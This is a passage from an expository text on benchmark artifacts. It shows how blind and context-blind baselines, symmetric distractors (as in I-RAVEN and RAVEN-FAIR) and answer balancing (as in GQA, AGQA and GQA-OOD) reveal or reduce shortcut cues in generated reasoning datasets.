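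Several 2026 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and planning include a blind test. In *SAW-Bench* (2026), the blind model receives the question, instructions and answer options. *Lost on Campus* (2026) finds little difference between a text-only model and either random guessing or choosing the most common answer for each task. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), models without video averaged 22% to 26% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. That test also removed information derived from the video, such as metadata, which might have revealed part of the answer.

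*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) repeats the blindfold comparison with an agent that chooses its own route. The agent reached none of the targets but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the blind control.

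## Raven-style matrices and answer-set bias

In Embodied Question Answering, a model could often guess the answer from the question alone. In a multiple-choice test, the options can also reveal the answer. This happened with generated versions of a puzzle that the British psychologist John C. Raven introduced in the 1930s to test intelligence.

A Raven-style matrix is a three-by-three grid of drawings, called panels, with the last panel missing. The solver works out which rules the panels follow and picks the missing panel from several options. Generated versions usually offer eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

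Suppose each panel contains one shape, and the puzzle has three rules. Every row contains a triangle, a circle and a square in some order. All the shapes in a row are the same size. Each shape is one shade darker than the one to its left. If the last row starts with a medium-sized white triangle and a medium-sized light-grey circle, the missing panel must contain a medium-sized dark-grey square.

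### Voting on each attribute

The generator also has to produce seven distractors. In the usual account of RAVEN, a 2019 data set of generated matrices, it makes them by changing one attribute of the correct panel at a time. This makes sense because if every distractor differed from the correct panel in shape, size and colour, a solver who had found only the shape rule could pick the right option.

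In the example below, three distractors change the shape, two the size and two the colour. The numbers in brackets show how many of the eight options have each value, and the last column gives their total.

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | square (5) | medium (6) | dark grey (6) | 17 |
| Distractor 1 | triangle (1) | medium (6) | dark grey (6) | 13 |
| Distractor 2 | circle (1) | medium (6) | dark grey (6) | 13 |
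| Distractor 3 | pentagon (1) | medium (6) | dark grey (6) | 13 |
| Distractor 4 | square (5) | small (1) | dark grey (6) | 12 |
| Distractor 5 | square (5) | large (1) | dark grey (6) | 12 |
| Distractor 6 | square (5) | medium (6) | white (1) | 12 |
| Distractor 7 | square (5) | medium (6) | black (1) | 12 |

A model can find the answer without looking at the matrix by combining the most common shape, size and colour among the answer choices, which gives the medium dark-grey square.

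The vote fails only when all seven distractors change the same attribute. Two distractors that change the same attribute must give it different values, or they would be identical, so each wrong value occurs only once. If n distractors change an attribute, its correct value occurs in 8 − n options, which is at least two unless n is 7.

A neural network that works from pixels could use this pattern without recognising shape or size, because the correct panel is also the one most similar to the others. It differs from each of the other seven in one attribute, for a total of 7 differences, while each shape distractor has 11 and each size or colour distractor has 12. GooseReason's programming items, with their one-token changes, have the same weakness.

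### Convergence in written exams

Exam writers call this flaw convergence. *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from the NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns that the option whose terms recur most often among the options is likely to be the answer, so examinees can guess it from the repeated terms alone.

It suggests removing the repeated terms, and adds that convergence is acceptable if it points to a wrong answer. Neither idea is easy to apply to a matrix generator. If the eight options had nothing in common, a solver could find the answer from a single rule. If the vote always pointed to a wrong option, a model trained on thousands of puzzles would learn to rule that option out. To reveal nothing about the answer, the vote would have to point to the correct option in exactly one-eighth of puzzles, the same rate as random guessing.

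Convergence is familiar enough that auditors check for it. In *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues (2016) checked 1,143 questions from Spain's medical residency exam for 18 flaws, including convergence. The share of questions with at least one flaw that rewards test-taking tricks fell from 30% in 2009 to 20% in 2012 and 2013. The researchers thought a better selection process probably explained the main drop.

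An exam board can catch and rewrite a flawed question, but a generator with a flawed rule for distractors repeats the flaw in nearly every item, including those used for training. A candidate who has never heard of convergence may not notice it in a single exam, but a model trains on thousands of labelled examples of it.

### Hiding the matrix

Researchers look for such patterns with a context-blind model, which receives the eight answer options but not the matrix. It is the counterpart of the blind models used for CLEVR and Embodied Question Answering. "Measuring Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks" (2018), which introduced the earlier data set PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), used this test.

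On puzzles like the one in the table, a context-blind model that had learned to vote would score 100%. A low score would be harder to interpret, because not every model can vote. Some models score each option separately and then choose the one with the highest score. With the matrix hidden, such a model receives only one option at a time, so it can't use the fact that five of the eight are squares. Its accuracy would be about 12.5%, and the test would miss the flaw. A useful context-blind test therefore needs a model that can compare the options with one another.

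In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) separated the information in the answer choices from the information in the question by giving four open language models only the choices from three text benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than a rule that always gives the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points.

The team then showed the models one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with ordinary four-option accuracy, they gave a model 1/k if it accepted k choices including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong choices, and 1/4 if it rejected all four. For example, accepting the right choice and one wrong choice earned 1/2, the expected score from guessing between the two.

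On ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the models scored lower when they saw one choice at a time than when they saw all the choices together. So some of their success came from comparing choices. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one choice at a time. HellaSwag's correct answers are human-written and its distractors are machine-written, so the style of a single choice may hint at whether it is correct.

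In the matrix example, the whole advantage comes from comparing the answer panels with each other. Seen alone, a medium dark-grey square is no more likely to be correct than a medium dark-grey circle. A model that saw the panels one at a time would have no reason to accept some and reject others, and it would get 1/8 under the same scoring rule, adapted to eight options.

### When success without the question is legitimate

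A model that answers without seeing the question may still be using a skill the test is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer language models only the answer choices and had them reason before answering. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

The team read 180 of the reasoning traces that three of the models wrote on ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The traces passed several consistency checks, but they may not show how the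 models reached their answers.

This defence doesn't work for matrix puzzles. Someone who knows some science can often infer the likely question about four energy sources, but no background knowledge reveals whether the shapes in a hidden matrix get darker or lighter, because the generator chose that rule at random. A context-blind score well above 12.5% is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the data than a similar result on a science test.

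One of the science questions has a flaw similar to RAVEN's, but in reverse. It asks what could demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This is only one question, but it shows that either the odd one out or the most typical option can reveal the answer. A model trained on a generator's output can learn from many examples which of the two applies.

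### I-RAVEN and the tied vote

I-RAVEN keeps the matrices but builds the options differently. The generator chooses three attributes and one alternative value for each. In the example, the alternative values could be circle, small and white.

The procedure starts with the correct panel, a medium dark-grey square, and adds a copy with the shape changed to a circle. It then copies both panels with the size changed to small, which makes four, and copies all four with the colour changed to white, which makes eight. The eight panels cover every combination of shape (square or circle), size (medium or small) and colour (dark grey or white).

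Each value now occurs in four options, so every vote is tied. Similarity doesn't help either, because every option differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three, which gives each option the same total of 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12 differences.

The generator could have produced the same eight panels by starting from any one of them. For example, it could have started with the small white circle and chosen a square, a medium size and dark grey as the alternatives. As long as all possible starting panels and alternatives are equally likely, the options contain no information about which panel came first, so no context-blind model can beat 12.5% on average.

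### Clues that halving leaves in place

Correct answers are not always equally likely, however. Suppose the third panel in each row of a matrix must contain as many objects as the first two together. If each panel holds one to nine objects, there are 36 possible ordered pairs for the first two panels. Only one of these pairs adds up to 2, but eight add up to 9, so large numbers are more often correct.

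If the generator picks one of these pairs at random for the last row, and then picks the alternative number evenly from the other eight, a context-blind model can do well by choosing the larger of the two numbers. For a total of s, the alternative is smaller with probability (s − 1)/8. The rule is therefore right

Σ (s − 1)/36 × (s − 1)/8 = 204/288,

or about 71% of the time, where s runs from 2 to 9. If the model guesses the other two attributes, it gets the whole panel right in 0.71 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18%, of puzzles. That is much less than 100% but still above 12.5%.

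How the generator picks the alternatives can also leave a clue. Suppose there are six equally likely sizes and the alternative is always one step larger or smaller. If the correct size is 1, the alternative must be 2. If the correct size is 2, the alternative is 1 only half the time. So when the options contain sizes 1 and 2, size 1 is correct two times out of three. Likewise, size 6 is correct two times out of three when the options contain sizes 5 and 6. A model that uses both clues gets the size right 58% of the time instead of 50%. Picking the alternative with equal probability from all the other sizes would remove these clues.

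These calculations for hypothetical generators show why a designer should still run a context-blind test after making the options symmetric. They are not evidence that I-RAVEN itself has either problem.

### Credit for solving only some of the rules

Halving the options also changes how much a model gains from an incomplete solution. The table compares the two designs for the worked example, assuming that the model knows the correct values of some attributes, ignores the vote and guesses among the remaining options.

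| Attributes the model has worked out | One change per distractor | Halved options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Size only, or colour only | 16.7% | 25% |
| Shape only | 20% | 25% |
| Size and colour | 25% | 50% |
| Shape and one other | 33.3% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

With the halved options, a model that learns only two of the three rules can still score 50%. The same model would score between 25% and 33% under the original design if it didn't use the vote. A score of 50% on the redesigned puzzles is therefore four times chance, but the model may still be unable to solve any puzzle completely.

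Scoring each attribute separately would show gaps that overall accuracy does not. The chosen panel shows whether the model got the shape, size and colour right, and guessing gives 50% on each. A model that scores 100% on shape and size but 50% on colour does no better than chance on colour.

Eight options also have room for only three independent two-way choices, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the matrix has a fourth rule, about the number of objects, but every option contains the same number, a model can answer without using that rule. Testing a fourth attribute in the same way would take sixteen options.

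### RAVEN-FAIR and the random tree

RAVEN-FAIR uses a different remedy. The generator again starts with the correct panel, but it creates each distractor by changing one attribute of a randomly chosen existing option, which can be the correct panel or an earlier distractor. As a result, the distractors no longer all derive directly from the correct panel.

If a line connects each new option to the one it came from, the eight options form a random recursive tree. *On joint properties of vertices with a given degree or label* (Lodewijks, 2022) defines this tree by the same process, which starts with one point and repeatedly connects a new point to an earlier one, with every earlier point equally likely.

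The average number of lines at each option is easy to work out. The second option always comes from the first. The third comes from the first with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 1/3, and so on, so the correct panel has on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.59

lines. The second option has one line to the first and on average 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/7 lines to later options, which is also 2.59. Later options have fewer.

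| Order of creation | 1 (correct) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lines | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.76 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

The tree's seven lines have 14 ends, so the eight options average 14/8, or 1.75, connections each. The correct panel usually has more connections than most distractors, and a context-blind model could use that.

How much a model could gain depends on how much of the tree it has access to. Suppose it had every link between options but not the order in which they were generated. Removing any option would leave the other seven in one or more branches. The best guess is the option whose largest branch is smallest, because options near the middle of the tree tend to have been generated earlier.

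This guess is certainly right if each of the correct panel's branches contains at most three options. If one branch contains four, the correct panel ties with the option at the start of that branch, and the guess is right half the time. If a branch contains five or more, the guess is wrong. For any k from 4 to 7, the chance that one of the correct panel's branches has exactly k options is 1/k. The accuracy is therefore

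1 − (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) − 1/2 × 1/4 ≈ 36.5%,

almost three times chance.

This is an upper bound, because the options don't directly show how they were derived from one another. Suppose the generator changes a square to a triangle and then changes that triangle to a circle, keeping size and colour the same. All three panels differ from one another only in shape, so the model can't identify which came from which. Such overlaps must occur because the generator makes seven changes to only three attributes.

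If each of the seven changes affected a different attribute, the whole tree could be reconstructed from the options. Each change would split the options into those with the old value and those with the new one, and choosing the majority value each time would lead to the middle of the tree. The majority vote that solves the original puzzles would then reach the full 36.5%. Puzzles with several objects per panel may have enough attributes for many of the changes to affect different ones, so this clue could be stronger there than in simpler puzzles. Measuring how much of it is usable requires training a context-blind model on the actual images.

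The three designs also differ in how close the distractors are to the correct panel. The table gives the average number of changes between a distractor and the correct panel, and the highest accuracy possible without seeing the matrix. These figures hold if all values are equally likely to be correct and the generator is equally likely to change them in any direction.

| Design | Average changes from the correct panel | Highest accuracy without the matrix |
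|---|---|---|
| One change to the correct panel | 1 | 100% in the example |
| Halving on three attributes | 1.71 | 12.5% |
| One change to a random option | 1.96 | 36.5% at most |

For the third design, the first column counts steps along the tree, and more than one step may change the same attribute. Under these assumptions, halving is the better of the two remedies because it removes the clue completely and its distractors are on average slightly closer to the answer. Halving is an example of using symmetric distractors, which any generator of multiple-choice items can do.

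### Why rankings can change

A model that does well on the original puzzles may have learned the rules, a majority vote among the answer options, or some of both. Researchers can test this by replacing only the distractors and keeping the matrices and correct panels. If accuracy falls sharply with the new options, the model was probably relying on the old ones. Harder distractors are unlikely to explain the drop, because the new ones make the puzzle easier for a model that has learned only some of the rules.

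Retraining the model on the new options tests whether it can learn the rules once the vote no longer works. A model can fail on the new options before retraining and pass afterward. This would mean that it was capable of learning the rules, but the original training data gave it an easier way to get the answers right.

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on which answer options are used. Suppose model A has learned only to vote, while model B scores each option separately and gets each attribute right 90% of the time. On puzzles with one change per distractor, A scores 100% and B scores about 73% or slightly more, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729. On the halved options, B still scores about 73%, but A drops to 12.5%. These models are hypothetical, and real ones probably fall between them. A published accuracy on "RAVEN" means little unless it is reported with the option sets used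 for training and testing.

Language models that have never trained on a benchmark may be less affected. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 language models on 820 commonsense questions designed to catch models that rely too heavily on the answer choices. The models did not appear to over-rely on the choices when they could also see the question, even though the questions came from data sets with high choices-only accuracy. A network trained on RAVEN, by contrast, is repeatedly rewarded for picking the most typical panel.

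## GQA and the smoothing of answer distributions

The designer of a matrix puzzle controls every panel and can give the wrong options the same pattern as the right one. A designer who generates questions from real photographs has less control, because most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated far more questions than they needed and then deleted many of those with common answers. Later benchmarks for video and general knowledge use adapted versions of this method.

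### From photographs to questions

GQA uses 113,018 photographs, most of them from Visual Genome, an earlier data set in which crowd workers described each picture's contents. Their descriptions form a scene graph like CLEVR's. The workers wrote in their own words, so Hudson and Manning merged synonyms, fixed typos and removed odd relations such as "hand hugging bear". This left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

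The generator has 524 question patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 by hand and made the other 274 by replacing words with slots in questions from VQA 1.0, an earlier data set of human-written questions about images. A slot can hold a long description, so "the apple" can become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". As in CLEVR, each pattern comes with a program that lists the reasoning steps.

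The generator avoids questions that contain their own answer, such as "What color is the red apple?" It also avoids asking about relations that often have several correct answers, such as what is on a table. Under these rules, it produced 22,669,678 questions.

### Decoys for questions with the answer "no"

To create a question with the answer "no", the generator needs a decoy, which is an object or attribute that doesn't fit the picture. A random decoy could produce "Is the girl eating a truck?", which a model can answer from general knowledge without seeing the picture.

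Suppose the scene graph records a girl eating a cake. The generator replaces "cake" with something that girls in other pictures are likely to eat and that fits with the other objects in this one. It might choose ice cream and ask, "Is the girl eating ice cream?" It chooses false attributes in a similar way, and might ask whether a red apple is green. A handmade list rules out decoys that are too close to the truth, such as pink for something orange.

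The crowd workers didn't describe everything, so an object missing from the scene graph may still be in the photograph. Before treating an object as absent, Hudson and Manning checked the photograph with object detectors. They set a low detection threshold, so they discarded the question if there were even weak signs of the object.

### Moving probability from the head to the tail

Hudson and Manning gave each question two labels based on its program. The global label is the type of answer, such as colour. The local label adds the subject, such as apple-colour. They balanced the answers among questions with the same global label, then among those with the same local label. Balancing only by global label could have left "red" as the usual answer for apples, even if it was no longer the usual answer to colour questions overall.

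Within a group, the procedure sorts the answers from most to least common, with counts c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ. At step i, the first i answers form the head and the rest form the tail. The procedure deletes questions from the head to bring the ratio

(c₁ + ... + cᵢ) / (cᵢ₊₁ + ... + cₙ)

down to a chosen limit b. It also keeps cᵢ₊₁/cᵢ, the ratio between neighbouring answers, between a minimum and a maximum. A maximum below 1 preserves the ranking, and the minimum stops any answer from being far more common than the next. No tail question is added, but the tail's share grows as the head shrinks.

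The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions about the colour of apples. The limit b is 1, so the head should be no larger than the tail. Each answer should have between 50% and 80% as many questions as the one ranked above it. When the head shrinks, all its answers lose the same proportion of their questions.

| Step | Red | Green | Yellow | Brown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
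| Start | 600 | 200 | 136 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Head is red | 400 | 200 | 136 | 64 | 800 |
| Head is red and green | 340 | 170 | 136 | 64 | 710 |
| Head is red, green and yellow | 200 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 444 |

At the first step, the tail has 200 + 136 + 64 = 400 questions, so red drops from 600 to 400. At the second, the head is red and green, with 600 questions together, and the tail has 200. Shrinking the head to 200 would leave green with 67, fewer than yellow. The 80% rule stops the deletions when green reaches 170, because 136 is 80% of 170. At the third step, the same rule stops yellow at 80.

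Always answering "red" is now right 45% of the time, down from 60%. The entropy of the answers rises 19%, from 1.55 to 1.85 bits, where the maximum for four answers is 2 bits. Making all four answers equally common would reduce the best guess to 25% accuracy, but would leave only 4 × 64 = 256 questions.

Hudson and Manning report that balancing raised the entropy of GQA's answers by 72%. The balanced version has 1.7 million questions, less than a tenth of the original 22 million. Smoothing accounts for only part of this reduction, because the team also removed questions that were too similar to others and adjusted the mix of question types. The 72% increase doesn't show how often a model can still guess correctly without seeing the image.

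### Keeping the ranking or reversing it

Hudson and Manning deliberately kept the real-world ranking of answers. They wanted to make guessing less successful while keeping the data realistic, and they could adjust the limits to favor either aim.

They contrasted this with the more drastic approach of Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), who in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* divided existing questions between training and test sets so that the same question type and answer never occurred together in both. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. All the models tested did much worse on this split, called VQA-CP, than on the ordinary one.

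Hudson and Manning objected that such a test may unfairly penalise a model for learning facts about its training data. They argued that people and machines can reasonably make an educated guess when they have no other information.

This is a good argument when the picture is blurred or the object is hidden. It is weaker for most GQA questions, where the picture contains the answer and the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can find it. Keeping the ranking also rewards guessing, since a model that always answers "red" for apples is right more often than one that always answers any other colour. GQA-OOD, a later benchmark based on GQA, measures accuracy on rare answers separately to expose such models.

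Reversing the answers can also be exploited. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP relied on knowing how its creators had built the split. A developer who knows that common training answers will be rare in the test can make a model give them less often without improving its vision. GQA's smoothing doesn't allow this particular trick, because the common answers are the same in training and test.

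### What a blind model scores on GQA

Hudson and Manning tested two rules that give the most common answer in a question's group, one using global groups and the other local groups. They also trained a blind LSTM, which receives only the question. The table compares the local rule and the blind LSTM with an LSTM that also receives image features, MAC (the strongest model they tested), and people. All figures are percentages. The last two rows group questions by subject, so they overlap with the rows above.

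| Question type | Local rule | Blind LSTM | LSTM with image | MAC | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.31 | 41.07 | 46.55 | 54.06 | 89.3 |
| Open | 16.99 | 22.69 | 31.80 | 38.91 | 87.4 |
| Binary | 47.53 | 61.90 | 63.26 | 71.23 | 91.2 |
| Choice of two named answers | 26.58 | 57.15 | 61.40 | 70.59 | 94.3 |
| Place or weather | 20.19 | 27.22 | 56.57 | 60.82 | 92.3 |
| Object | 54.00 | 74.33 | 75.90 | 81.49 | 88.1 |

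The paper's abstract gives the blind LSTM's overall score as 42.1%, but the results table gives 41.07%. By either figure, the blind model answers about three-quarters as many questions correctly as MAC.

On open questions, the local rule beats the global rule by less than half a point (16.99% against 16.52%). Knowing that a question is about an apple, and not only that it asks for a colour, therefore helps a simple guesser very little, which is what the local balancing was meant to achieve. The LSTM beats the local rule by almost 6 points, so the rest of the wording still contains useful clues.

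The 14-point difference on binary questions is partly misleading. GQA counts "Is the apple green or red?" as binary, but the local rule doesn't use the two options in the question, so it can answer "yellow". The LSTM can learn to pick one of the options, and random guessing between them would score 50%. On questions of this kind, the LSTM scores 57.15%, which is 31 points above the local rule but only 7 above random guessing.

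Hudson and Manning describe the LSTM's results on binary questions as "not far above chance". It scores 61.90%, about 12 points above chance, and adding image features raises that by only 1.4 points. On questions that compare objects, image features lower the score from 57.79% to 56.62%. They help most on questions about the place or weather, where they double the score.

On VQA 2.0, which pairs most questions with two similar pictures that have different answers, blind models scored 67% on binary questions and 27% on open ones. On GQA, they scored about 5 points lower on both types. The comparison is only approximate because the two data sets have different questions, but it suggests that blind models kept much of their advantage after smoothing.

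In a transfer test, MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than the blind LSTM trained on GQA itself. Differences in vocabulary and question types explain some of this result, but training on questions from GQA's generator still helped at least as much as seeing the images.

Hudson and Manning proposed other measures to supplement accuracy. Plausibility is the share of a model's answers that occur at least once with the question's subject anywhere in the data, so "red" is plausible for an apple and "purple" isn't. The blind LSTM scored 87.30% and MAC 84.48%, so plausibility can't show whether a model used the image. Consistency is how often a model that answers one question correctly also correctly answers the questions whose answers follow from it. The LSTM scored 68.68%, MAC 81.59% and people 98.4%, so consistency separates them better.

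### The gap on object questions

The object questions, most of which ask whether something is in the picture, show the largest sign of a remaining artifact. The local rule scores 54.00% on them, so the answers are split almost evenly once the subject is known. The blind LSTM scores 74.33%, and most of its 20-point advantage must come from words that the labels ignore.

As in a CLEVR question family, the answers to a group of GQA questions can be balanced overall but skewed for individual questions. For example, the answers to questions about bags could be evenly split even if the answer to "Is there a plastic bag?" were usually "yes" and the answer to "Is there a bag to the right of the door?" were usually "no".

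These clues may come from the decoys. A program that picks plausible but absent objects may favour different combinations of words from those common in the crowd workers' descriptions. GQA's published results don't test this explanation.

MAC's accuracy on GQA rose with the number of words in a question, even though questions with a single reasoning step were easier than those with several. Hudson and Manning suggested that longer questions may contain more clues. But MAC also receives the image as input, so a longer description might just help it find the right object.

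### AGQA and a fixed target for smoothing

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) extends GQA's method to videos of people doing everyday things at home. Its scene graphs also record when each action starts and ends, so the generator can produce questions such as "What did they tidy after snuggling with a blanket?" It used 28 programs to produce 192 million questions about 9,600 videos.

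Its decoys share either an object or a verb with something in the video. If a person opens a door, a decoy question may be about opening a refrigerator or fixing a door, but not about washing a window unless the video contains washing or a window.

The team balanced broad types of reasoning first, then narrower groups based on each question's content. For binary questions, they deleted items until both answers were equally common. For open questions, they used a version of GQA's head-and-tail procedure with a fixed target: the most common 20% of answers could cover at most 30% of the questions. They ignored the rarest answers, up to a total of 5% of questions, and stopped deleting when another deletion would have changed the ranking of answers by frequency. If a pass didn't reach the target, they lowered the limit b and ran another.

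In a group with ten answers, the top two can cover at most 30% of the questions under the target. The other eight then cover at least 70%, an average of at least 8.75% each, and the second most common answer must be at least as common as that average. The most common answer is therefore right at most 21.25% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equally common. The team chose the target by trial, seeking the smoothest results possible without deleting more than 90% of the questions.

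As in CLEVR, many questions could be shortened without changing the answer, for example by dropping "before washing a dish". The team deleted questions until dropping such phrases changed the answer in about half of the cases.

Balancing the answers and the mix of question types left 3.9 million questions. HCRN, a video question-answering network, scored 47.42%, and a blind version scored 47.00%. The blind version scored 72.12% on questions about whether something exists or happens, although "yes" and "no" were equally common answers.

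### Finer groups in AGQA 2.0

Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2022), in *AGQA 2.0*, traced much of this to the group labels. The first version put "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" in the group "holding-dish" and balanced the answers within that group. But someone who is about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people often hold dishes. The second half of the question therefore made "yes" more likely, and the balancing did not account for this.

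The new version includes the time phrase in the label, so the answers must be evenly distributed among questions about holding a dish before opening the refrigerator. Questions about the order of two events can describe an object indirectly, for instance as the thing the person was holding. These descriptions also gave clues, so the team used the questions' programs to define the groups. The table shows HCRN's percentage accuracy on both versions.

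| Question type | AGQA, blind | AGQA, with video | AGQA 2.0, blind | AGQA 2.0, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 72.12 | 72.22 | 50.10 | 50.01 |
| All binary | 57.93 | 58.11 | 49.12 | 47.97 |
| Open | 36.50 | 37.18 | 31.24 | 36.34 |
| All | 47.00 | 47.42 | 40.11 | 42.11 |

The blind model and the full model both lost their advantage on existence questions, so the full model's 72.22% on the first version had almost nothing to do with the video. None of the three blind models tested scored more than 51% on binary questions overall.

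The team made other changes at the same time, including removing ambiguous descriptions and one template for existence questions, so the finer groups may not explain the whole drop. The drop is still the best available evidence about the similar gap in GQA, where a blind model scored 74.33% on object questions. It suggests that extending GQA's labels beyond the subject would remove much of that advantage.

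On open questions, adding the video raised HCRN's score by less than a point on the first version and by 5 points on the second, so the stricter version is a better test of whether a model uses the video. The blind model still scored 31.24%, while the most common answer accounts for only 13.05% of open questions. As on EQA v1, part of this gap may come from the model recognising the kind of question.

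Finer groups are practical only because a generator can produce so many questions. AGQA 2.0 kept about 339,000 of the 86 million existence questions it generated, or 0.4%. A small, handwritten benchmark would have too few questions left if it discarded the same share.

### ReasonVQA and balancing by property

*ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied GQA's idea to questions that also require general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of the country where this church is located?" Its generator connects objects in photographs to Wikidata, an online database of facts, and follows up to three links between facts to build a question.

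They grouped the questions by Wikidata property, such as "architect" or "height", and kept only the ten most common answers in each group. They then deleted questions with the most common of these answers, starting with images that had the most questions, while keeping the answers in the same order of frequency. On a subset of 78,007 questions, 20 rounds removed 26,100, or about a third.

Balancing had a small effect on scores. When models had to produce their own answers, 10 of 13 did worse on the balanced version, and the largest drop was 3.1 points. GPT-4o fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. These models hadn't trained on ReasonVQA, so they had no chance to learn its answer frequencies. Scores may have fallen only because the deleted questions were slightly easier. The comparison doesn't include a question-only model, which could have shown how much of the answer pattern remained after balancing.

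Such a baseline would be especially useful for the models that Tran and colleagues did train on the data. The smallest, PaliGemma-2-3B-Mix, improved from 40.1% to 66.8%, and they took this as evidence that the data set is effective for reasoning with knowledge. But they had split the images to give the training and test sets similar answer distributions, and the subset's 78,007 questions used only 22,368 different wordings. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning which answer usually goes with a wording, as the blindfold models did on EQA v1.

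Balancing the correct answers also does not remove any clues in the multiple-choice options. For questions about dates, the generator randomly picks up to three wrong dates from within ten years of the correct one. If it picks three, and earlier and later dates are equally likely, the correct date is the second earliest of the four in 3/8 of questions. Always choosing the second earliest date would then score 37.5% without using the question or the picture, compared with 25% for random guessing.

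## GQA-OOD and accuracy on rare answers

GQA's balancing reduced the skew in its answers, but the same answers stayed the most common. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* that overall accuracy on GQA rewards models for learning this remaining skew, because errors on rare answers barely lower the average.

GQA-OOD scores common and rare answers separately. "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", a term for test items that differ systematically from the training data. Here it means questions whose correct answer is rare for that kind of question, such as "blue" for the color of a rose.

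### Dividing the answers into head and tail

GQA-OOD takes all its questions from GQA. It uses GQA's local groups, which sort questions by type and subject, and keeps only those with skewed answers, meaning the normalized entropy of the answers is below 0.9. Embodied Question Answering used the same measure to remove skewed questions.

Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. All other answers form the head. Suppose a group has 100 questions and four answers, with counts of 60, 20, 10 and 10. The entropy is 1.57 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.79 when normalized, so the group stays. The average count is 25, so the cut-off is 30. The head is the answer with 60 questions, and the tail is the other three answers, with 40 questions in total.

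A model that always gives the most common answer scores 60% on this group overall, 100% on the head and 0% on the tail. "Rare" describes the tail only loosely, though, because one of its answers is correct for a fifth of the group's questions. A stricter multiplier of 0.5 lowers the cut-off to 12.5 and leaves only the two answers with 10 questions each in the tail.

The entropy filter keeps about a tenth of the groups in GQA's validation set but 39% of the questions. The test set is much smaller, with 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. A tail accuracy near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

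### Checking the metric on a biased model

To test whether tail accuracy detects bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD, a model that applies attention to objects found by a separate detector, on two versions of GQA. One was the usual balanced training set. The other was the original unbalanced set, which they split into ten parts, each about the size of the balanced set, and they averaged the results.

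| Measure | Balanced training | Unbalanced training | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy | 60.7 | 59.8 | 1.4% |
| Tail accuracy, multiplier 1.2 | 45.4 | 41.9 | 7.7% |
| Tail accuracy, multiplier 0.5 | 33.8 | 29.5 | 12.9% |
| Tail accuracy, strictest cut-off | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.7% |

Total accuracy hardly changed, while tail accuracy fell more as the answers became rarer. The metric therefore responds to the skew in the training data, but this doesn't show that the second model guessed more. An unbalanced training set of the same size also gives the model fewer examples of rare answers to learn from.

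### Head and tail scores

The team then compared seven models on the test set. Two are blind to the image: one gives the most common answer in the training data for each broad type of question, and the other is an LSTM that reads only the question. LXMERT, the strongest of the other five, had also trained on about 9 million pairs of images and text.

| Model | All | Tail | Head | Head minus tail |
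|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 6.3 |
| Blind LSTM | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 |
| BUTD | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 7.0 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 4.7 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 7.9 |

Every model did worse on the tail. The gap widened as the team tightened the cut-off, and for the rarest answers, accuracy fell to about 30 points below the overall score. The wrong answers also tended to be common ones. LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of tail questions at the usual cut-off and to 42% at a multiplier of 0.3.

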